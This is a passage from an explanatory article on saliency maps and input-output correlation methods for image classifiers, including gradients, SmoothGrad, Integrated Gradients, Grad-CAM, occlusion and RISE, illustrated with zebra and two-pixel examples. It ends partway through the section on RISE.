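# Pixel-level saliency and input-output correlation as explanations of image classifiers, and the human judgement they require

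## What a pixel-level explanation shows and what the viewer must add

An image classifier is a program that sorts digital photographs into a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra", "horse" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their builders and users usually cannot tell from the program itself why it put a photograph in a particular class. A common attempt to explain this is a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a second image the same size as the photograph. Its bright areas mark the pixels that mattered to the output, and a person then has to work out what those areas mean.

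### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many simple units, which each combine numbers from the previous layer into a new number, called an activation. Activations in the early layers tend to respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers respond to larger structures. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which traces named properties through a network's layers, gives the example of "car", which barely registers in the early ones. The last layer gives each class a number, called the class score or logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction.

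During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights with which a classifier's units combine their inputs until its scores fit the labels that people have given to a large collection of images. Nobody programs in a rule such as "zebras have stripes". *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025) dates the breakthrough of this approach to 2012, when a network that had learned its features from raw pixels beat systems with hand-designed features in ImageNet, a photograph-labelling competition. Engineers could look up the features in a hand-designed system, but a trained network has no such list. It has weights and activations, and whatever corresponds to "stripes", if anything does, may be scattered across them.

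### What is in the map

Suppose a classifier gives its highest score to "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra standing side-on in dry grass. A saliency method gives every pixel or small region a number, called its attribution, for its importance to that score. The attributions can be shown as colours over the photograph. They might form a bright patch on the zebra's flank and a fainter one along the neck, with almost nothing on the grass or the sky.

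Methods differ in how they calculate the numbers. Gradient methods compute how the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Other methods repeatedly cover different combinations of parts of the photograph and record how the score varies with the presence of each part. This relationship is an input-output correlation, which researchers can also measure across a data set instead of across masked copies of one image. Both kinds of method usually present their results to the viewer as a picture.

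A saliency map applies to one image and one class. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) describes a saliency method as taking an image, a class and a classifier and returning a value for each pixel. For a photograph of a zebra, the map for the "horse" score may highlight different areas from the map for "zebra". Maps also differ in how they display these values. In the maps used in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), red marks pixels that count towards the class and blue marks pixels that count against it; other maps run from dark to bright on a single scale. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies such display choices because they may influence whether a person thinks a map fits an object.

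The term "saliency map" has an older meaning in the study of human vision, where it is a map of how strongly each place in a scene stands out from its surroundings. Researchers use it to predict where people's eyes will go. *Saliency-based Sequential Image Attention with Multiset Prediction* (2017) traces this idea to Koch and Ullman, and its first computational model to Itti. A white egret next to the zebra would be bright in such a map because it catches the eye, whatever its effect on any classifier's "zebra" score. People often say that a classifier's heatmap shows "where the model looks", which blurs the two meanings. An ordinary classifier takes in every pixel and has nothing like a gaze that settles on the flank and skips the grass. A bright flank in the heatmap means only that the score depends more on those pixels, by the method's measure.

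### Which property of the lit patch mattered

A zebra's flank is striped, black and white, high in contrast and covered in short hair, and the belly forms a long curved edge against the grass. All these properties occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch on the flank in a saliency map is consistent with the classifier using any of them.

Two people can study the same saliency map carefully and interpret it differently. An ecologist who wants to use the classifier to count zebras in pictures from automatic cameras in a reserve takes the highlighted patch on the zebra's flank to mean stripes, since that is how she would tell a zebra from the other animals on the plain. The engineer who maintains the software notices that the brightest pixels lie along the line of the belly, and he suspects the classifier is responding to the outline, or perhaps just to the contrast between black and white.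 Both readings are consistent with the map. To find out who is right, they would have to alter the photograph, for instance by repainting the flank plain brown within the same outline, and run the classifier again.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the same difficulty with a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts was decisive, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. In another of their examples, a network estimates the ages of three people from their portraits. All three maps highlight the region around the eyes, yet the estimates are 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and 60 or above. Something about the eyes must differ between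 the portraits, but the maps do not show what.

Some properties of an image have no location. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the brightness or contrast of a whole photograph can affect the score, but that a map cannot attribute these properties to particular pixels. They suspect that maps even distract people from them. Missing features cause a similar problem. If tall grass hides a zebra's legs and the classifier misses the animal, there are no leg pixels to mark. So when the ecologist and the engineer assume that the decisive property lies somewhere within the highlighted patch, they are adding something that the map does not show.

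The answer also depends on the comparison the viewer has in mind. Stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, but a head and four legs would better distinguish it from a striped deckchair. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that people may misread a map when nobody has stated the comparison. Their example is a map that highlights the texture of a husky's fur. The texture could be a good reason for choosing "husky" over "shih-tzu" but irrelevant to choosing "dog" over "cat".

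### Whether one zebra stands for all of them

The map of the zebra is a local explanation because it concerns one image, whereas a global explanation concerns a whole class or data set. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between the reasons for a specific output and the overall logic of the classifier. People who look at a local explanation often want a global one. The ecologist, for example, wants to know how the classifier will handle the next ten thousand photographs, not this one in particular.

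The engineer is more confident here than the ecologist. He reasons that the same weights process every image, so a network that depends on the flank in this photograph will probably depend on it in others. The ecologist thinks of her own photographs, where many zebras face the camera and show hardly any flank, and of the night images, which are taken in infrared. If the classifier finds those animals too, it must also be using something else. Both arguments are sensible, and a single map is not enough to decide between them.

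Even when viewers are sure what a feature is, it is hard for them to apply it to the next image. Alqaraawi and colleagues note, among the obstacles, that the feature may appear at another angle or scale, and that the map can't be used to work out how far the score would fall without it. Features may also interact, so that a flank matters much more when the head is hidden. Viewers can look at more maps, but somebody must choose the photographs, and a person can study only so many. An unlucky or convenient selection of side-on zebras would strengthen the engineer's belief even if it were false.

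Global explanations, by contrast, may establish that a network has units that respond to stripes without showing whether those units affected the classification of a particular photograph. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that local and global explanations, taken alone, both leave interpretation to the user.

### Whether the reliance is acceptable

Suppose further tests convince both viewers that the classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras in general. The engineer is satisfied because stripes are a real and distinctive property of the animal. The ecologist is less satisfied because zebras in her reserve roll in mud and tourists put up striped awnings. A classifier that needs clean stripes and little else will miss some of the muddy zebras and count some awnings as zebras.

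If the map had highlighted the dry grass, both would have suspected a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Many cases are less clear. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph of a train in which the map highlights the rails underneath, and they suggest that the network has learned to recognise trains when rails are present. This might not matter for sorting a picture archive, since trains and rails appear together in most photographs. But if a system that warns people of approaching trains relied on rails in the same way, it would set off alarms at an empty track.

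Whether the classifier *should* rely on stripes is a different kind of judgement from the other two. Whether the stripes mattered, and whether they matter for most zebras, are questions of fact about the classifier that a better method or an experiment could in principle answer. Whether it should rely on them depends on what the classifier is for and which mistakes its users can accept, and no map of the network's workings contains that information, however accurate. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between explaining why a system behaved as it did and justifying the behaviour as correct. A heatmap is an explanation in this sense, but it is easy to mistake for a justification, particularly when it highlights the area a sensible person would have pointed to.

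### Faithful maps and plausible ones

A map can support several readings, and a theory from Yang and colleagues may help explain how people arrive at theirs. They propose that people who have no explanation expect the classifier to decide as they would. Given a map, people compare it with the one they would have drawn for each possible class, and lean towards the class for which the two are most alike. The theory addresses which class people expect more than which property they credit, but it would fit the ecologist rather well. She would have circled the flank herself, with the stripes in mind, so the map seems to confirm that the classifier used the stripes, although it highlights only the flank.

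Jacovi and colleagues reach a similar view from research on how people explain one another's behaviour. They argue that a saliency map shows which part of the input affected the network's internal state, but not what that state represents. People fill this gap with assumptions, often by analogy with human thinking, and discover that an assumption is wrong only when the classifier later does something that contradicts it.

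Agreement between a map and a viewer's expectations is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. A map that highlights the grass around the zebra may be faithful but implausible, and it would be valuable as a sign that something has gone wrong in training. It is more dangerous when the classifier depends on the grass but a flawed method highlights the flank, because nobody has any reason to look further. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, accordingly require an explanation to reflect the model's internal reasoning and not merely seem plausible.

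Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful, though. Fel observes that a complete list of the network's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could understand it. Any picture that a person can understand has to leave out most of the computation. Jacovi and colleagues treat faithfulness as helpful but not strictly necessary. They consider an explanation successful if it gives people an understanding that new observations do not contradict. That standard is reasonable for someone who keeps testing, but it offers less protection to a viewer who stops after one map that looks sensible. Even a perfectly faithful map would leave this viewer to decide between stripes and outline.

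Unlike pixel-level explanations, concept-level explanations start with a property that a person names, such as "striped". The method then returns one number for how the "zebra" score depends on that property over a whole class of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced one such method, TCAV, in which a set of example images defines the property.

With either type of explanation, we can ask how much of the conclusion the method computed and how much the person supplied. In the ecologist's case, the map gave a location, and she supplied the idea of stripes, the comparison with other zebras and the standard for judging them. It remains to be seen whether the division is as uneven with real classifiers and viewers, and whether measuring a named property changes that division or only moves the person's contribution to an earlier step.

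## Gradient saliency maps: from raw derivatives to Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained a photograph classifier by taking the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and displaying the derivatives as an image. Later gradient methods keep most of this procedure and change whichever step caused problems. All of these methods produce numbers with an exact mathematical meaning, but viewers often interpret the resulting image differently.

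### The derivative as a picture

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier so simple that it hardly needs explaining. Its score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers and $w_c$ is an equally long list of weights. Pixels with large weights matter to the class and pixels with weights near zero do not, so a picture of the weights would explain the classifier for every image at once.

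A deep network's score is not a weighted sum. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, it behaves almost like one, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The weights of this local approximation are the derivatives

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

which together form the gradient. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value increased slightly and the rest of the image stayed as it was. Software obtains all of them in a single backward pass through the network by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights.

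A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three, so the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colours. The map therefore doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justify dropping the signs with the example of a ball. The derivatives are negative when the ball is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one, but the classifier should call it a ball in both cases. They found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs, but kept the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost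 black.

The bright pixels in such a map are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, a separate claim that they tested in a competition for drawing boxes around objects. Their program took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then used colour to assign the rest. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes. So gradient maps do tend to find the object, but the program needed colour to fill in the outline because, as the researchers note, the map may pick out only the object's most distinctive part.

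### Grain, contributions and clipped signals

Raw gradient maps look grainy, with bright specks scattered over places that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may really depend on those pixels, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply that its value at a single image means little. To examine the second explanation, they moved from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that people could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal.

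Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. The researchers had no correct map to compare against, so they tested plausibility by judging whether the highlights fell on the object in 200 randomly chosen images. If the scattered pixels did matter to the network, averaging would make the map look better but less faithful to the network.

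Another change concerns what the numbers measure. In a weighted sum, a pixel contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so a large weight on a black pixel with value zero adds nothing. *Gradient times input* carries this over to deep networks with the attribution

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation can be poor. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a unit that outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x = 10.01$ the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and the remaining −10 to the unit's constant. Multiplying by the photograph also makes the map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness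 may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it to study the features of a network built only from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image. Most units in such networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks any backward signal that is itself negative:

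$$R_{n} = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0),$$

where $X_n$ is the ReLU's input, $R$ is the signal travelling backwards, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not.

The resulting pictures are crisp and show details such as whiskers and eyes. However, they are no longer derivatives of the score, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that they can miss inputs that count against the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a more serious problem. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method produces nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". A viewer who saw only the "tiger cat" map could easily mistake its fine detail for the reasons behind that label.

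### A classifier with two pixels

Averaging and clipping do nothing for a fault of the gradient that a very small classifier is enough to show. Its images have two pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The score rises with total brightness until it reaches 1, then stays there. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, in which a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it don't affect the score.

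At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). The map of Simonyan and colleagues would be entirely black, although the classifier gives its highest possible score and can only have based it on these two pixels. Gradient times input is also (0, 0). SmoothGrad hardly helps, because even with 20% noise, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 would have a sum below 1. Covering one pixel also leaves the score at 1, so the problem is not limited to gradients.

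Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat region by comparing the image with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there". Their method, Integrated Gradients, fades the baseline gradually into the image, computes the gradient at every stage and adds the gradients up:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

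The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For the two-pixel classifier with baseline (0, 0), the images along the way are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and their scores are $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative for each pixel is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 from then on, so its integral is 0.5. The factor in front of the integral is 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

These attributions add up to 1, which is also the change in score from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(1,1) = 1$. The agreement holds for every image and baseline and is called completeness:

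$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of the attributions their meaning. Completeness also provides a practical check on the calculation. A program must approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, usually 20 to 300, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add steps if the attributions do not sum to roughly the change in score.

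The two results are compatible. The gradient of (0, 0) means that a tiny change to either pixel would not alter this image's score. The (0.5, 0.5) from Integrated Gradients means that each pixel accounts for half of the rise in the score as the image brightens evenly from black.

Brightening the pixels evenly is a choice. If the left pixel brightens fully before the right one starts, the left gets all the credit and the attributions are (1, 0), while the opposite order gives (0, 1). Both pairs satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over all possible orders, as a method from economics does, also gives (0.5, 0.5) for this classifier. The results differ for a classifier that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs 1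 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas the average over orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each proof singling out Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Three rules with the same attributions

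Even a reader who accepts the straight path cannot infer the classifier's rule from the attributions (0.5, 0.5). The table compares the original rule with two others, all at the input (1, 1) with a black baseline.

| Classifier | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Score with one pixel blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\, x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
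| $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2-1)$ | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The classifier in the top row gives a full score if even one pixel is white, so its rule is roughly "left or right". The bottom classifier gives a score of zero unless both pixels are fairly bright, so its rule is roughly "left and right". The middle classifier averages the two pixels. Integrated Gradients returns the same numbers for all three. The gradient is different for each classifier here, but it would be the same for the top classifier and one that always outputs 1.

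If the two pixels stood for stripes on a zebra's flank, "or" would describe a classifier that needs one stripe, and "and" would describe one that needs a pattern. Neither kind of map can express "or", "and" or "striped", because each attribution belongs to a single position, while "striped" is a relation among many positions that can appear anywhere in the image. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

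### Black stripes on a black baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's integrated gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and its baseline. If both are black, the difference is zero, and so is the attribution, however much the classifier depends on that pixel. Gradient times input has the same problem because it implicitly uses a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, a map multiplied by the input can never highlight the ball.

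Maps of zebras are hard to interpret for this reason. With a black baseline, the darkest stripes have attributions close to zero, and only the white stripes can easily receive large ones. A white baseline reverses this. In either case the map may be striped because the zebra is, and an ecologist could mistake this for evidence that the classifier uses stripes. Sundararajan and colleagues display their maps by multiplying the photograph's pixels by the attributions, which darkens the dark stripes a second time.

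"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends that the baseline for Integrated Gradients have a score near zero and contain no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline for an image of an elephant, traces of the microscope might appear in the elephant's map. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, and the paper prefers black partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

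Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they choose black because it is the background of every image. A photograph taken on a savannah has no such obvious background, and the choice of baseline can decide the whole result. If the two-pixel classifier's baseline had been mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), the score would have been 1 from the start, and both attributions would have been zero.

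### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels, each of which records how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the image. In their networks, the grids of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14. They expect this layer to offer the best compromise, because its units respond to object parts and still preserve information about location.

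Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight for the class in question. The weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to the channel's activations, averaged over all grid positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, with negative results set to zero:

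$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this turns 196 numbers, each covering a square 16 pixels wide, into about 50,000. The smooth outline of the coloured blob comes from the interpolation.

Unlike guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM separates the cat from the dog. It was also somewhat better than the pixel gradient for drawing boxes around objects. For one widely used network, boxes for the top predicted class failed in 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with the pixel gradient. Both figures include the 30.4% of images in which the predicted class was wrong.

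The weighted sum also discards information about properties. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to curved outlines. A cell on the zebra's flank gets the value 2 if it receives 1 from each channel, but also if it receives 2 from the stripe channel and 0 from the other. The engineer and the ecologist, who disagreed about outline and stripes, would see only the total.

Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the coarse map does not show why the network predicted "tiger cat". They therefore multiply it by the guided backpropagation map to get Guided Grad-CAM, which shows the cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears in fine detail. They describe the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. They may be right, but Guided Grad-CAM is weak evidence for this, because Grad-CAM supplies only the location and the stripes come from the guided backpropagation map, which looked nearly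 the same for "boxer".

Grad-CAM requires a convolutional layer, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute attention values for how much each patch draws on the others. Nguyen and colleagues describe replacements that combine these values, sometimes with gradients. These methods still only mark regions of the image.

### What the attributions do not allow a user to infer

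People usually want to learn from a map both where the score came from and how it would change if the image were different, for instance whether removing the hospital's watermark from an X-ray would change the classifier's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, preprint 2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that a large family of methods cannot in general answer questions about such changes.

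The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a classifier's score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, the method gives each pixel the attribution it would receive if its function were the whole classifier. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

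A classifier that depends on a single pixel shows how the proof works. A method that satisfies linearity and completeness must give that pixel an attribution equal to the score at its present brightness minus the score at the baseline. Suppose the present brightness is 0.6, the baseline is 0, and two classifiers both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at 0.6. The first classifier's score is still rising at 0.6, while the second's peaked at 0.5 and is now falling. The pixel receives an attribution of 1 in both cases, yet brightening it would raise the first score and lower the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two kinds of behaviour near the image, one can choose the rest of each curve so that the attributions match.

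They state the result in the language of statistical tests. A user looks at an attribution and decides between two hypotheses about the classifier, such as "insensitive to this pixel" and "sensitive to it". Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. A perfect test would score 1 on both. For complete and linear methods,

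$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so the two add up to at most 1, which a user could achieve by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the pixel's value would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the pixel is irrelevant. Completeness does give the numbers a meaning, but it concerns the total change since the baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this is generally not what the user is asking about.

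The theorem bears on Sundararajan and colleagues' use of Integrated Gradients to explain a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found negative attributions for pixels inside the lesions and positive ones for pixels around the rims, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. It may well do so, but the signs alone do not establish how the grade would respond to a sharper or fainter rim. Someone would have to alter the photographs to find out.

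The theorem assumes that the classifier could be any function from a rich collection that includes sharply bent ones, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A particular trained network may be better behaved than the worst member of that collection, and for a weighted sum, all these methods give the right answer. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values do not generally add up to a change in score, but this is not evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable.

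To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, they trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, three of them made up of small images. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the output responded, and checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, also performed close to chance on the images. These results are fairly strong evidence against reading a heatmap pixel by pixel. Their implications are less clear for a viewer who looks at a whole bright flank, because one pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments on images tested only single pixels.

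Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then answering it directly by running the classifier on many altered inputs. They calculate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether ten watermark pixels matter more than nine times out of ten, without false alarms. That is a lot of computation for one question about ten pixels, but the answer would not depend on a baseline.

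### Why a zebra, and why not a horse

Choosing a question for a saliency map to answer includes choosing what to compare the class with. Elisha and colleagues, whose husky example showed how a missing comparison misleads people, sort these questions along two dimensions. The first is whether the question concerns a class by itself ("Why a sports car?") or against an alternative ("Why a sports car and not a convertible?"). The second is whether the class is narrow, such as "husky", or broad, such as "dog". The dimensions combine, so one can also ask why the classifier chose "husky" over all other dogs. Elisha and colleagues place Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients among the methods that explain a single class without an alternative.

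A small calculation shows how much the comparison can matter. Let $h$ be the brightness of a pixel on the zebra's head and $b$ that of a pixel on its body, and suppose that

$$S_{\text{zebra}} = 2h + b, \qquad S_{\text{horse}} = 2h.$$

The gradient of the zebra score is 2 for the head and 1 for the body, so the head is brighter on the map. To see why the classifier prefers "zebra" to "horse", we take the gradient of the difference $S_{\text{zebra}} - S_{\text{horse}} = b$, which is 0 for the head and 1 for the body. The head disappears from this second map because it raises both scores equally, but both maps are faithful to the same classifier and photograph.

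A saliency map can be computed from either a class's score or its probability, and a viewer who sees only the finished heatmap can't tell which was used. If "zebra" and "horse" are the only classes, the probability of "zebra" depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a map of the probability also leaves out the head. With more classes, the map combines comparisons with all the others, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score, while Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1 and list probabilities beside their example images.

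Elisha and colleagues also propose tests that match the question a map is meant to answer. For a map that explains one class against another, they black out the highlighted regions in steps of 10% and record how the gap between the two probabilities changes. A map can do well on a test that tracks only the probability of "zebra" but badly on one that tracks the gap between "zebra" and "horse". The ecologist would need the second test because she has to keep horses out of her count. If the map passed, she would know that this classifier uses the body to tell the two animals apart, but not whether it uses the stripes.

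## Correlating inputs with outputs: covered patches, random masks and patterns in the data

Anyone who can run a classifier can alter a photograph, run it again and see how the score changes, without gradients or access to the network's weights. Over many such runs, researchers can measure the input-output correlation for each part of the photograph. They can also measure this correlation across a data set of unaltered photographs, though the two measurements sometimes conflict for the same pixel.

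### A grey square moved across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network was recognising the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class, and repeated this with the square in different positions across the image. The recorded probabilities form a map, and the lowest values mark the places where covering the photograph reduces the probability most. Researchers call this method occlusion.

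One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. A strong activation inside the network therefore does not prove that the feature matters to the class. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, although they illustrate this with only three photographs.

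Occlusion needs one run of the classifier for each position of the square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

### Two pixels, either of which is enough

Occlusion fails on the two-pixel classifier with the score $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, just as the gradient did. Covering either of two white pixels leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, describe the same problem with a face, where covering an eye or the mouth alone may hardly lower the score, but covering both together may lower it a lot.

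The alternative is to cover the pixels in every combination. Let $m_1$ be 1 if the left pixel keeps its value and 0 if it turns black, and define $m_2$ in the same way for the right pixel. The four combinations give one score of 0, when both pixels are black, and three scores of 1. The correlation between the left pixel's presence and the score is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m_1 f] - \mathbb{E}[m_1]\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\sigma_{m_1}\sigma_f} = \frac{0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.433} \approx 0.58,$$

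where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the four runs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The right pixel has the same correlation.

The results differ because either pixel is enough for a full score. Restoring the left pixel changes nothing if the right one is white, but raises the score from 0 to 1 if the right one is black. Occlusion makes only the first comparison, while the correlation takes both into account. Occlusion's zero correctly shows that this image would keep its score without the left pixel, but it doesn't mean that the classifier ignores that pixel.

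### RISE

A photograph has far too many combinations to try them all, so Petsiuk and colleagues take a random sample. Their method, RISE, draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid with smooth transitions between cells, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the photograph by it, which dims the "off" areas to black. The classifier scores the result. After $N$ masks, the value of the pixel at position $\lambda$ is

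$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $M_i$ is a mask, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here one half. The map is thus an average of the masks in which masks with higher scores count for more. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one standard network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50.

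*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smooth transitions, the value is the mean score over all the runs that kept the pixel. The difference between this mean and the mean score over all runs is the covariance of $M(\lambda)$ and the score, divided by the probability of keeping the pixel. Since the overall mean and this probability are the same for every pixel, RISE ranks pixels by their covariance with the score. A pixel with no effect gets the overall mean, which is rarely zero, so only the differences within a RISE map carry information.

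The table applies these measures to the three two-pixel rules that had identical Integrated Gradients. Each value holds for both pixels.

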